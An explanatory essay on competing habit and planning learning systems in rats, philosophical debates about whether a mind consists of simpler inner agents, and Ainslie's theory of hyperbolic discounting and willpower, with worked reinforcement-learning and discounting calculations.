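# Competing learning systems in the brain and the idea that a mind is made of several agents

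## What a learning system is, and the question of who acts

Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s that the mammalian brain learns to choose actions in more than one way. An animal can predict an action's probable result and judge whether it wants that result. It can also repeat actions that were rewarded before, without predicting their results. The two methods usually lead to the same action, but after a sudden change in the world they can lead to different ones, and the animal then behaves rather as if two parties inside it disagreed. This behaviour connects the neuroscience to an older idea, which philosophers, psychologists and economists have each developed differently, that a mind consists of several simpler agents. It remains open whether the parts of such a mind act, the whole animal acts, or neither is an agent in any useful sense. Engineers now face the same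 question about artificial systems that contain several learners.

Turner and Balleine (2023) reported a clear case of the conflict in *Stimulus control of habits*. They trained twenty rats to press levers for sucrose pellets. Each rat always had two levers in front of it, and different combinations of sound and light signaled which one would deliver a pellet. Both levers delivered the same kind of pellet. After training, they let every rat eat pellets freely on three occasions. Each time, they then injected half the rats with lithium chloride, which makes a rat feel sick, and the other half with harmless salt water. By the third occasion, the sickened rats ate far less. When these rats were returned to the levers, with the signals running but no pellets arriving, they pressed about as much as the healthy ones and still chose the correct lever for each signal. They pressed less than the healthy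 rats only in a later session, when pellets arrived again.

So a rat that had come to avoid a food went on pressing the lever that used to deliver it. It is hard to say simply that "the rat" was pressing, because the rat had also turned against the pellets. A second experiment, with 23 rats, makes this harder still. For the last three training sessions, Turner and Balleine made one signal unreliable, so that its lever delivered food on only half of the signal's appearances. Sickened rats then pressed that lever less than healthy rats did, but the two groups showed no detectable difference under the reliable signal. So the same animal, in the same session, acted on its aversion to the food at one lever but not at the other.

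Nelson and Killcross (2013), in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, had earlier given rats amphetamine for a week before training, which makes habits form sooner. Among the rats that then trained without any further drug, the sickness treatment left lever pressing unchanged but reduced visits to the food tray, the next step after a press. Across all the rats in that experiment, sickened animals visited the tray at about 39% of their training rate and the others at about 109%.

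An animal that doesn't adjust when its food changes isn't necessarily acting out of habit. As Turner and Balleine point out, it may be confused, or its ability to plan may have failed, so it matters that their rats still matched the levers to the signals. Turner and Balleine also concede that the sickness may have spoiled the taste of the pellets while the rats pressed for some other feature, such as relief from hunger. In that case, the rats would have been planning to get something the injections hadn't affected.

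### The terms of reinforcement learning

Most of the theory about such cases comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science. Julia Haas, writing for philosophers, describes it as the study of how an agent can optimise its behaviour by learning from its interactions with its environment. One of her examples is a baby plover that learns to survive by hopping around.

A *state* is the situation as the learner registers it, for example that the noise is on, the light is steady and both levers are out. An *action* is something the learner can do there, such as pressing a lever or going to the tray. *Reward* is a single number for how good or bad the immediate result is, say 1 for a pellet and 0 for nothing. It depends on the animal's condition, since the same pellet is more rewarding to a hungry rat than to a full one. *Value* is the total reward the learner can expect from some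 point onwards. A lever press yields no food, so its reward is 0, but its value is high if it reliably leads to a full tray. Theorists usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step late and 0.81 if it arrives two steps late. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

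The learner's goal is a good policy, but only in the sense that the mathematics scores policies by the reward they bring. A common way to find one is to estimate the value of each action in each state, written Q(s,a), and usually take the action with the highest estimate. The competing systems in the rat differ in how they produce that estimate.

### Two ways to put a value on a lever press

Model-free control means choosing by stored values learned from past reward, without predicting what an action leads to. After each action the learner revises one stored number:

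Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The arrow means "replace the old number with". The reward that has just arrived is r, the state the learner is now in is s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest number it has stored for any action available there. The learner uses that number as an estimate of all the reward still to come, so it can update without waiting to see that reward. The whole bracket is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the reward now expected, minus the reward previously predicted. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error is added to the old number.

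If each press ends the episode, there is no next state and the γ term is 0. With α = 0.5, a pellet worth 1 and a starting value of 0, the first press raises the value to 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The error halves with each press, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on. If the value reached 1, the pellet would be fully predicted, the error would be 0, and the value would stop changing.

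If the rat must press and then visit the tray, the γ term gradually passes value back from the food to the steps before it. On the first round, the visit earns a pellet and its value rises to 0.5, but the value of the press stays at 0 because the press led to a state that was still worth 0 at the time. With γ = 0.9, the value of the press rises to 0.5(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225 on the second round and to 0.45 on the third.

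Now make the rat sick in another cage. It presses no lever there, so no prediction error occurs for pressing and the stored number stays where it was. When the test begins and no pellet comes, a number of 0.75 drops to 0.375 after one fruitless press, but it drops in healthy rats too, so the two groups should behave alike. They did. (The toy sum exaggerates the speed. Turner and Balleine's rats pressed most in the first block of the test and then kept up a steady rate through the remaining seven, so any real learning rate must be far smaller than 0.5, or something besides this rule was at work.)

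Model-based control means choosing by working out an action's likely consequences from a learned model of the world:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′)[R + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

T(s,a,s′) is the learned probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is what that result is worth now. The γ term is the best the learner could do from there on, which it finds by applying the same formula again at each further step. The sum Σ runs over every state that might follow, weighting each by its probability.

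Suppose a pellet worth 1 follows four presses in five, and the episode then ends. The formula gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and after enough presses a model-free learner's stored number would also hover around 0.8. If sickness then changes the pellet's worth to −1, the formula gives −0.8 before the rat touches the lever again, while the stored number is still near 0.8. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide the model into three parts: which situations follow from which actions, which foods or other outcomes occur in those situations, and how desirable each outcome is at present. Sickness changes only the third.

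Stored values save the brain computation. With three possible actions at every step, a search ten steps deep has to compare 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while using stored values takes one look-up for each available action. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory. The drawback is that this memory can't be corrected piece by piece, because a cached value is a single number for how good an action has been, with no record of what contributed to it. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain that a learner who hears that a road is blocked therefore can't subtract the affected portion. It has to take the road and get a worse result than expected, probably several times.

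The two formulas alone do not make two systems. Daw and colleagues place them at the ends of a spectrum and note that engineers often combine them, for instance by searching a few steps ahead and using cached values where the search stops. A chess player does something similar in the middle of a game.

### When two learners count as two systems

Having two ways to solve a problem doesn't imply having two separate systems in the brain. For example, a person can find seven times eight by remembering it or by adding up eights. If two learning systems are separate, they should store different information and learn from different teaching signals, and each should keep working when the other is damaged.

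It follows from the formulas that one system stores cached values, while the other stores a set of probabilities, outcomes and their current worth. The teaching signals also differ, because a model of the world can improve without any reward. It learns from the state prediction error, the mismatch between the situation predicted to follow an action and the one that followed. In a common version of this calculation, a learner that gave a pellet a probability of 0.8 and then sees one has an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, it raises the estimate to 0.9 and lowers the probability of "no pellet" from 0.2 to 0.1.

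An unrewarded maze separates reward prediction errors from state prediction errors. If all values start at 0, a rat exploring the maze has a reward prediction error of 0 at every turn, so its cached values never change, but its map can still improve. Dolan and Dayan recount the classic finding that rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to it. In a human counterpart, Gläscher and colleagues first taught people which states led to which and only afterwards told them the rewards. Brain imaging linked reward prediction errors to the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and state prediction errors to parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. But Dolan and Dayan also report a related study in which ventral striatal activity followed prediction errors computed from model-based values, so the division is not clean. They mention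 the possibility that one system trains the other.

For the test of damage, Drummond and Niv compare two sets of experiments on rats. After long training, intact rats keep pressing for a food that sickness has spoiled, but rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, an outer part of the same deep structure, press less. After moderate training, intact rats press less, but rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a frontal region, keep pressing. These opposite effects are hard to explain by one injury simply being worse than the other. The prelimbic result is weaker evidence, because an animal that can no longer plan might keep pressing out of confusion, even if it had no habit system. The striatal result avoids this problem because those rats became better at taking the state of their food into account after losing tissue, which makes sense if the damage removed something that had been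 overriding an intact planner.

### Three answers

A system can be independent in this way without being an agent. One kidney keeps working when the other fails, but we do not think of kidneys as having aims. The reinforcement learning sense of "agent" does not help much either, because engineers use the word for whatever chooses the actions in the problem they have set up. That may be a whole robot, or a component that monitors the robot's battery and treats the rest of the robot as its environment. In this sense, the number of agents in the rat depends on where a theorist draws the boundaries.

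In a slightly stricter but still minimal sense, an agent must register its situation, have a standard of its own by which results are better or worse, and select among alternatives based on both, so that a change in either would change what it does. It need not have consciousness or language. A thermostat comes uncomfortably close to qualifying, and one can exclude it only by insisting that its standard belongs to whoever set the dial.

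On one view, the parts of the rat meet this condition, and the habit learner presses the lever while the planner, which would have stopped, loses. Drummond and Niv begin their primer with a similar image, a person who must decide "which inner voice to listen to", though they don't mean it literally. This view treats the disagreement as real. But as Daw and colleagues describe them, the two controllers estimate the same quantity, long-run reward, by different methods, which makes them more like two forecasters with different data than two parties with different aims. A defender could reply that the habit learner's stored value, learned when the pellets were good, keeps the rat working for them after it has turned against them, and that this is as much of a separate aim as a simple agent could have.

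Another answer is that the whole organism acts, and the learning systems are only the means by which it does so. Drummond and Niv also write this way when they say that animals are neither habitual nor goal-directed by nature and can switch between the two even within one chain of actions. Their example of a person who has moved house and takes the turn to the old address while talking to a friend fits this answer well, because no one would say that somebody else made the turn. Anyone who gives this answer still has to explain how one agent can avoid a food and work for it at the same moment.

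It is also possible that neither the parts nor the whole is the agent. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists held that learning only strengthens connections between stimuli and responses, as in a telephone switchboard. Dolan and Dayan quote Edward Tolman, an opponent who caricatured this view as an animal responding "helplessly" to stimuli that "call out" its movements. One can accept the view without the caricature. The noise starts, a connection strengthened by past pellets carries the signal through, and the lever goes down, so the press has causes but no agent. Planning can likewise be described as arithmetic over learned probabilities, but the stimulus-response view has more trouble explaining the unreliable lever, which the rats did press less when they no longer wanted its food. One could say that the rat is an agent only when it presses the unreliable lever.

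## Explaining a mind by simpler agents inside it, from 1960

Plato took inner conflict as evidence that a person has parts. In the *Republic*, his Socrates argues that the same thing cannot do opposite things in the same respect at the same time, so someone who both wants an object and shrinks from it must have at least two parts, one for each motive. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, retells Plato's story of Leontius, who comes upon a pile of corpses, longs to look and abhors the idea, and finally looks while screaming at his own eyes. Plato ended up with three parts, which translators usually call reason, spirit and appetite.

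The principle rules out a soul with no internal differences, but it gives much less support to inner agents. Socrates illustrates it with a man who stands still while moving his hands, which are parts of him but have no motives. Leontius could equally be one agent with two reasons, curiosity in favour of looking and shame against it, much as one rat can find a pellet both filling and nauseating. The argument also does not settle where to stop dividing, since hunger and thirst can conflict too, which would split appetite. Roelofs distinguishes two meanings of "self". A "persona", such as a personality or a set of commitments, emerges from mental processes, while a "substrate" underlies those processes and makes them possible. On his view, conflict can reveal several personas in one person, but the substrate in which they conflict remains one.

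Even if we accept the three parts, reason is the part that deliberates, but deliberation is what we wanted to understand about the person.

### The little man in the head

Philosophers use the word homunculus, Latin for "little man", for a part of a mind that a theorist describes as if it were itself a small agent with a job. The problem with homunculi is clearest for vision. If seeing requires an inner viewer, then that viewer also sees, and so needs a viewer of its own. As Gloria Balderas Rosas (2014) recounts in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, Descartes warned his readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes inside the brain looking at the images on the retina, although he also suggested that the soul might look at them. Lance Nizami (2017) adds in *Reductionism ad absurdum* that the little man would need something like eyes to watch the neurons fire and a brain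 to remember what he saw, and that brain would need another little man.

Jerry Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, gave a comic version of the corresponding account of action. In it, a little man in the head keeps a library. When someone intends to tie a shoe, he fetches the book on tying shoes, reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand, and pushes the button with that label. Wheels, cogs and levers then move the hand. He continues until he reaches the word "end", then returns the book to the shelf.

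### Making the parts stupider

The psychologist Fred Attneave published the basic reply to the regress in 1961. In a passage quoted by Nizami, he argued that a regress starts only if the homunculus has to "do everything". A theorist can keep putting one homunculus inside another, provided each lacks some functions of the one around it. For example, the outermost might detect edges, store names and decide, the next only store names and decide, and the innermost only decide. The series ends because each homunculus has fewer functions than the last. Attneave supposed that for any behaviour there must be at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it.

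Nizami thinks the reply fails. If one homunculus controls two functions, and the homunculus inside it already controls one of them, then the outer one really controls only the other. The same subtraction applies at every layer, so the outermost homunculus also controls a single function. But this looks more like a description of Attneave's proposal than a refutation, because ten parts that each do one thing make an ordinary division of labour. Nizami also points out that neurons do not sit inside other neurons. That counts against a literal nest, but platoons can make up a company without anyone standing inside anyone else, and he discusses the army comparison himself. His underlying complaint, that intentionality (the property thoughts have of being about something) cannot come from parts that lack it, is harder to dismiss. Subtracting functions does not answer it without an account of how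 the simple parts at the bottom could add up to the clever whole at the top.

In Fodor's account, the instructions in the little man's book provide the explanation. He admitted that he knew of no correct theory of the faculties that apply them, and called the little man their "representative pro tem", a stand-in that makes the gap in our knowledge explicit. A theorist could then fill that gap with further lists of instructions. Fodor imagined the little man ringing up a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose own workers search the input for traces of lace or bend the fingers of the left hand. Stich and Nichols call Fodor's account perhaps the earliest philosophical account of this strategy.

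Robert Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), generalised the strategy. One can explain a capacity by breaking it into other capacities, of the same system or of its components, and showing that exercising them in a programmed order amounts to exercising the original. An assembly line can build a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are organised in a certain way. Someone who doesn't know how to cook can bake a cake by following a recipe in which no single instruction takes special skill.

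Some analyses of this kind are worthless, and Cummins gives a test. An analysis becomes more interesting as the component capacities become less sophisticated than the whole and more different from it in type, and as the organisation needed to bridge the gap becomes more complex. His bad example explains the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts. The heart's throbbing does contribute to the total, but this explains noise by noise, and the organisation of the parts explains almost nothing.

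Daniel Dennett gave the reply its best-known form in the 1970s, in a passage that Bryce Gessell and Felipe De Brigard (2018) quote in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. He describes a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer divides the job among evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, which Dennett calls "homunculi with a vengeance", then divides each of these into a team of smaller and less clever homunculi. The simplest ones only add and subtract, or pick the larger of two numbers when told to, and a machine can replace them. Philosophers say that the theorist has then "discharged" the homunculi.

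### A lunch, worked down to a switch

A woman in a canteen chooses pasta over soup and curry because, she says, it was filling and fairly cheap. One level down, a theorist might propose a lister that registers the dishes on offer, an evaluator that scores each one and a chooser that takes the highest score. All three are still fairly intelligent, so the theorist divides them again.

Let the evaluator consist of three look-ups and a calculator. The look-ups return a remembered taste out of ten, a figure out of ten for how filling the dish is, and a price in pounds. The calculator doubles the taste, adds the filling figure and subtracts the price:

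- Soup: 2 × 5 + 2 − 3 = 9
- Curry: 2 × 8 + 4 − 9 = 11
- Pasta: 2 × 6 + 6 − 5 = 13

The chooser compares two dishes at a time, so it doesn't need to understand the whole menu. It starts with soup's value of 9, replaces it with curry's 11, then replaces that with pasta's 13. Each step requires only the ability to pick the larger of two numbers, the level at which Dennett stopped dividing agents into simpler ones.

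In binary, 13 is 1101 and 11 is 1011. Comparing them means finding the first place from the left where they differ. Both begin with 1, but in the second place 13 has a 1 and 11 has a 0, so 13 is larger. A switch that closes when one wire is live and the other dead can detect such a difference, and a few more switches can move the comparison along to the next place. Doubling a binary number is even easier, since it only adds a 0 at the end.

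By this stage no part wants lunch or knows what pasta is. But the example leaves out its hardest step. The look-up that returns 8 for the taste of curry must first recognise curry, and recognising a dish, like recognising a face, is far harder to write out as a list of stupid steps than comparing two numbers. The example also doesn't explain how the weight on taste came to be doubled. If a homunculus set that weight by reflecting on what this woman cares about, it would be nearly as clever as she is, and the regress would return. Learning can avoid this, because a model-free learner can adjust its stored numbers by arithmetic alone.

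### Lycan, Minsky and the neural network

"She took the pasta because it was cheap" and "the chooser kept the 13" explain the same event in different ways. Dennett named these two kinds of explanation in 1969. A personal explanation concerns what the person thinks, feels or does, and a subpersonal one concerns the states and processes of her parts. As Zoe Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Dennett meant both to be psychological. Psychologists such as Attneave were already describing subsystems as discriminating, evaluating and remembering, and Dennett wanted to defend the practice. Some later philosophers, including John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, instead used "personal" for explanations by reasons and "subpersonal" for explanations by non-psychological causes.

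Drayson stresses that Dennett's distinction does not specify how the two kinds of explanation fit together. William Lycan, who named the approach homuncular functionalism, claimed that to have a belief is to have a certain state of affairs in one or more of one's subagencies, and that its role in the whole institution makes it that belief. On this theory, the woman believes that pasta is cheap if, say, her price look-up holds a low figure that her evaluator consults in the right way. But some states in the hierarchy aren't anyone's beliefs. Drayson's examples include the rules of grammar that a child supposedly stores and the early stages of vision that turn light intensities into edges. A person can't report these states or reason from them.

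Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, developed a similar theory in *The Society of Mind* (1986). His best-known example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder turns on Begin, Add and End, and Add turns on Find, Get and Put. Builder only switches other agents on and off, but together with all the agents beneath it, it can build towers. This hierarchy fits Dennett's account, but Minsky cared more about how to construct a mind than about defining belief. He also gave his agents rivals. Builder competes with Wrecker, whose job is to knock towers down, and an agent whose subordinates conflict for long loses strength against its own competitors. His theory therefore accounts for conflict as well as competence, which brings it closer to Plato's than Attneave's nest was. A joke in John Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* chapter (1996) suggests that Minsky thought his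 theory differed from Dennett's. He calls Dennett the best current philosopher and adds that he "doesn't understand my society-of-mind theory".

Neural networks cast doubt on the neat charts that gave each job its own box. In a 1991 chapter, Lycan considered whether his theory was compatible with "parallel distributed processing", the name for networks of many simple units that share the work. In a passage that Carrie Figdor quotes in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, he requires only that the homunculi not "simply parrot" the capacity they explain, and that they form a team whose members are more specialised and less talented than the person. These conditions don't require a separate box for each job, so a network can in principle meet them.

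A unit's activity may not show whether it is one of the team members. In the same volume, *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett, 1989) describes a network that can still tell dogs from cats almost as well after losing the unit one might call the dog homunculus, because it is always active when the subject is dogs. The network fails, however, when it loses units that seemed to carry only noise. Dennett still saw virtues in his pyramid, but he now contrasted two ways of staffing it. In a university bureaucracy, someone defines the posts in advance, from provost down to teaching assistant, and then fills them. Natural selection and learning are more like party organisers who put whoever turns up to work on whatever seems worth doing.

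Networks easily fit the lowest level of Lycan's theory, since each unit does little more than combine its inputs. But they may have no identifiable parts at the middle levels, where the theory places evaluators and rememberers. Lycan can reply that his theory defines roles, and that a thousand units may fill one role jointly while each also helps to fill others. This saves the theory, but a part that exists only as an overlapping pattern in a network is a weaker candidate for an agent than a clerk at a desk.

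### Whether a part can remember or decide

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that neuroscientists commit a "mereological fallacy" (from the Greek for "part") when they describe a brain in psychological words that make sense only for a whole animal. Drayson suggests that such critics might draw a parallel with water, which is wet although its hydrogen and oxygen atoms are not. According to Balderas Rosas, Bennett and Hacker consider this a question about concepts, which no experiment on a brain could answer. They follow Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or be blind.

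Dennett answers that psychological words apply to the parts in a diluted sense, because the parts behave enough like persons. Figdor quotes him crediting them with "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" capacities. Balderas Rosas describes a dilemma: a theorist who applies psychological words to the brain commits the fallacy, and one who withholds them can no longer use Dennett's method. But Bennett and Hacker permit analogical, derivative and figurative uses, and words with a second meaning. When a theorist says that the price look-up remembers, this can mean that it holds a number and returns it on request, which anyone can check. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the look-up recalls the day it learned the price. Balderas Rosas also reports that Bennett and Hacker consider the attribution itself a source of fallacious arguments, not a fallacy. On that reading, Dennett can keep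 his vocabulary if he draws no conclusions from the words' undiluted meanings.

Figdor objects from the opposite direction, denying that a part must be stupider than the whole. Scientists often credit both with the same capacity, and nobody minds. A machine lifts boxes partly because its camshaft lifts valve covers, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. In her view, explaining a capacity by parts that share it is incomplete but not circular. She thinks people see a special danger in psychology only because they find the mind mysterious. Rotation is not mysterious, since we know it from tops and ballerinas and have equations for determining when something is rotating.

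Figdor argues that psychologists now have such equations too. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It describes a choice between two answers, such as whether a blurred picture shows a face or a house, as the accumulation of noisy evidence up to a threshold. In a toy version, the picture is a face, and each glimpse adds 1 to a running total with probability 0.6 or subtracts 1 with probability 0.4. The viewer answers "face" when the total reaches +k and "house" when it reaches −k. With k = 1, the viewer is right 60% of the time after a single glimpse. With k = 3, accuracy rises to about 77%, but an answer takes about 8 glimpses on average. With k = 5, accuracy is about 88% and an answer takes about 19 glimpses. People show the same tradeoff between speed and accuracy when an experimenter tells them to hurry or to be careful.

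Researchers have also used the model to study whether a genetic flaw affects the decisions of fruit flies, though they had to test whether it applied to flies. Figdor concludes that if the model also fits a part of a brain, we may say that the part decides. In that case, modern homunculi explain no more than the "dormitive virtue" that Molière's doctor cited to explain why a potion puts people to sleep.

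Figdor's case against a general ban on explaining a capacity by parts that share it seems strong, though the planet is a poor example, since the spin of its nuclei contributes almost nothing to its rotation. Her positive proposal is less secure. A speck of dust drifting at random between two walls obeys equations similar to those used to model decisions, but it does not decide which wall to hit. Excluding the speck requires judging that its movements are not responses to evidence, and the equations do not supply that judgement. Figdor partly allows for this, because she also requires some prior familiarity with the capacity and accepts that a word's meaning may shift when a model is applied in a new field. She also still needs discharge, the step at which a capacity is explained by parts that lack it. She asks for a mechanical account of how the things at each level realise the capacity,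 and since a brain does not have infinitely many levels, at some level a capacity to decide must come from parts that cannot decide. If she is right, the descent to that level need not be gradual.

### Dennett moves the bottom

Dennett changed his mind about homunculi more than once. In a Big Think interview, *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he recalled that his first book had disparaged the idea of replacing the little man with a committee, which he later came to see as progress. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, described homuncular functionalism as a strategy from old-fashioned artificial intelligence. In a passage that the blog *Man Without Qualities* (2008) reproduces, he wrote that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". Most cells in the body may be willing slaves, but he now thought that brain cells must compete for the energy and raw materials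 they need to thrive.

Dennett's 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, still explains a mind by simpler and simpler agents, but it reaches automata at a lower level. The motor proteins and microtubules inside a neuron are still automata, but the neuron itself is more enterprising than the obedient clerk he had imagined. Gessell and De Brigard list findings that support his view that neurons are complex. Neurons pass signals directly through structural links as well as across synapses, release transmitter into the surrounding space, where it affects whole circuits, and seem able to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time.

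Gessell and De Brigard think the change creates a bigger problem for Dennett than he realised. Someone who starts from the person and works down expects to find encoders and retrievers under memory, then simpler parts under those. Starting instead from neurons with concerns of their own, they may find a network that predicts the presence of some property P because P matters to that network. P need not appear anywhere in the analysis of remembering, so the two hierarchies might never meet, and neuroscientists who look for the encoder in a brain scan might be looking for something that isn't there.

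They present this as a possibility and don't describe a brain system in which the mismatch has occurred. It also depends on the step from "neurons are complicated" to "neurons have wants", which the findings don't require, since weather is also complicated and has no wants. Dennett gives a better reason for the step, which is that neurons descend from single-celled organisms that had to look after themselves. Even then, one can describe a neuron as competing for supplies and separately analyse what it contributes to memory.

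### Jobs and aims

Cummins defines a part's function relative to an analysis of what the whole can do. A man on an assembly line has the function of fitting doors because we cite that work when we explain how the line makes cars. He probably wants his wages, and may not want any cars. A door-fitting machine has the same function and wants nothing. Knowing a part's function therefore doesn't tell us what aims it has, if any, or whether it shares the aims of the whole.

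Homuncular functionalism does support the idea that agency comes in degrees. A thermostat comes close to passing the minimal test of agency. The comparer in the canteen only just passes, because it registers two numbers and applies a single fixed standard, "larger". The evaluator passes a little more clearly, because changes in taste, fullness and price can all alter its output. The woman can also question the standard, skip lunch or change her mind about cheap food. The same reasoning applies to the controllers in reinforcement learning. One may call the rat's habit learner a simple agent in this minimal sense, but showing that it wants pellets, or wants anything on the rat's behalf, would take further evidence.

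## Bargaining among a person's interests, from 1975

Leontius wanted to look at the corpses and, at the same time, wanted not to. More often, inner conflict is spread over time, as when someone resolves at breakfast not to drink and pours a whiskey at noon. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie has built a theory of the mind on such changes of preference. In a 1975 paper, two books and many articles, he argues that a person contains competing interests, each sustained by its own kind of reward, and that willpower is a bargain among them. Ainslie divides the mind by what its parts aim at, whereas homuncular functionalism divides it by the jobs they do, so his parts, if they exist, have aims by definition.

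### Preferences that flip as a reward comes near

*Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's 2001 book of the same name, quotes a demonstration that Ainslie gives to roomfuls of people. He asks them to choose between a $100 check they can cash now and a $200 check they can't cash for three years. More than half usually take the $100. He then offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, and virtually everyone takes the $200, though this is the same choice with six years added to both delays. The checks are imaginary, and the demonstration doesn't test whether people change their minds after six years.

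Experiments give firmer evidence. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, cite a 1995 study by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein in which over 90% of participants switched from a smaller, earlier cash award to a larger, later one as the delay before both grew. Pigeons choosing between amounts of food show the same reversal. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, also describes animals that pecked a key only to avoid a later choice between a small, immediate portion and a large, delayed one. A wish to please the experimenter or cultural lessons about saving can't explain the animal results.

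Ainslie traces the reversal to the way reward loses value with delay. The usual formula, which the psychologist James Mazur published in 1987, is

V = A/(1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, k is the person's impatience, and V is what the reward is worth to them now. Valuing a delayed reward in inverse proportion to its delay is called hyperbolic discounting.

If k = 1 and delays are in days, a reward of 60 now is worth 60 and a reward of 100 tomorrow is worth 100/(1 + 1) = 50, so the person takes the 60. If both rewards are three days further away, the 60 is worth 60/(1 + 3) = 15 and the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 4) = 20, so she plans to wait for the 100. When the three days have passed, she takes the 60, although neither reward has changed.

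This happens because an extra day matters less when the wait is already long. A reward loses half its value between today and tomorrow, but only a fifth between the third day and the fourth. The discount factor γ of reinforcement learning instead removes the same fraction for every day of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. With γ = 0.5, the rewards are worth 60 and 50 today, and 7.5 and 6.25 when both are three days further off. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 60 and 90 today, and 43.7 and 65.6 three days further off. An exponential discounter can be impatient or patient, but the passage of time alone doesn't change her from one to the other.

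Ainslie reports that hyperbolic curves fit the choices of animals and people better than exponential ones. But in *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), he concedes that in some studies of adults' financial choices, an exponential curve fit about half of the participants better. He presumes that these people discounted hyperbolically as children and later learned to compensate. This may be true, but it makes adult data a weak test of the theory, because the theory can then explain both hyperbolic and exponential choices.

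### What an interest is

In Ainslie's theory, an interest is a set of learned processes within a person that one kind of reward maintains. An interest in whiskey might include noticing bars, keeping a bottle at home and making excuses. Drinking rewards these tendencies, so they persist, while tendencies that are no longer rewarded die out. An interest in sobriety depends on other rewards, such as clear mornings and finished work. Scott-Kakures describes populations of interests that partly cooperate and that compete for survival. The biological language fits because nobody designs interests or assigns them roles.

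Ainslie therefore doesn't expect to find a fixed set of interests at fixed places in the brain. He argues, among other things, that the same interest can be farsighted toward one competitor and impulsive toward another. In his example, someone who values good long-term relationships has to restrain a wish for revenge on a rival. But revenge takes planning, so the interest in revenge must in turn hold back an urge to strike too soon, and perhaps an urge to panic halfway through. Two brain modules, one built for foresight and one for impulse, could not switch roles like this. Interests also vary widely in how long they prevail. Scott-Kakures mentions compulsions such as miserliness, which may hold for years, and addictions, which hold for hours or days. Ainslie places pains and itches at the short end of the same scale.

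All of a person's interests compete in one internal marketplace, with reward as the currency. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that without a common scale, a person would be unable to make some choices.

Interests are better candidates for agency than the rat's learning systems in one respect. An interest in whiskey and an interest in sobriety favour different outcomes, whereas the learning systems both estimate long-run reward. But an interest has no senses or memory of its own. Ainslie credits both sides of an inner conflict with the person's full cognitive abilities, so they are like factions in a legislature that share its library and staff.

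On this account, weakness of will is a preference reversal. Scott-Kakures applies the account to the novelist John Cheever, whose journals record guilt at three in the morning about his drinking, and reaching for the whiskey each noon. In the early morning Cheever prefers an evening's work to a drink, at noon he prefers the drink, and afterwards he prefers the work again. At each moment he does what he most wants. Scott-Kakures points out that many philosophers had a different case in mind, that of someone who reaches for the bottle while judging, at that moment, that it would be better not to. Ainslie explains this judgement as a weak personal rule, a bargaining move that failed. Scott-Kakures also wonders whether Ainslie's discount curve explains Cheever's drinking or only represents it. The curve would do more than represent the drinking if it also led to predictions about something other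 than reversals, and Ainslie thinks it does.

### Settling several choices at once

The curve that makes people give in also offers them a way to hold out. Suppose that the choice between 60 now and 100 a day later comes round every three days, and that the person must settle several rounds together. Experiments suggest that the value of a short series is the sum of the separately discounted rewards. With k = 1, the totals on the first day are:

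| Rounds settled together | All smaller rewards | All larger rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 + 15 = 75 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| 3 | 75 + 8.6 = 83.6 | 70 + 12.5 = 82.5 |
| 4 | 83.6 + 6 = 89.6 | 82.5 + 9.1 = 91.6 |

The smaller rewards are still worth more in total over three rounds, but the larger ones are worth more over four. Only the first of the smaller rewards is immediate. In every later round both rewards are delayed, and the person values the larger one slightly more. By the fourth round, these small margins add up to more than the 10 she gives up today.

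Exponential totals never flip this way, because each further round raises both sides in the same proportion. With γ = 0.5, a round three days later counts for an eighth as much, so four rounds total 68.6 against 57.1, which is still a ratio of six to five. Ainslie makes the same point with curves on which a single reward of 10 is worth 1 when it is ten days away. For ten such rewards spaced ten days apart, the exponential total is 1.11 and the hyperbolic total is 3.08. Distant rewards can therefore add up to a substantial incentive for a hyperbolic discounter, but hardly for an equally impatient exponential one.

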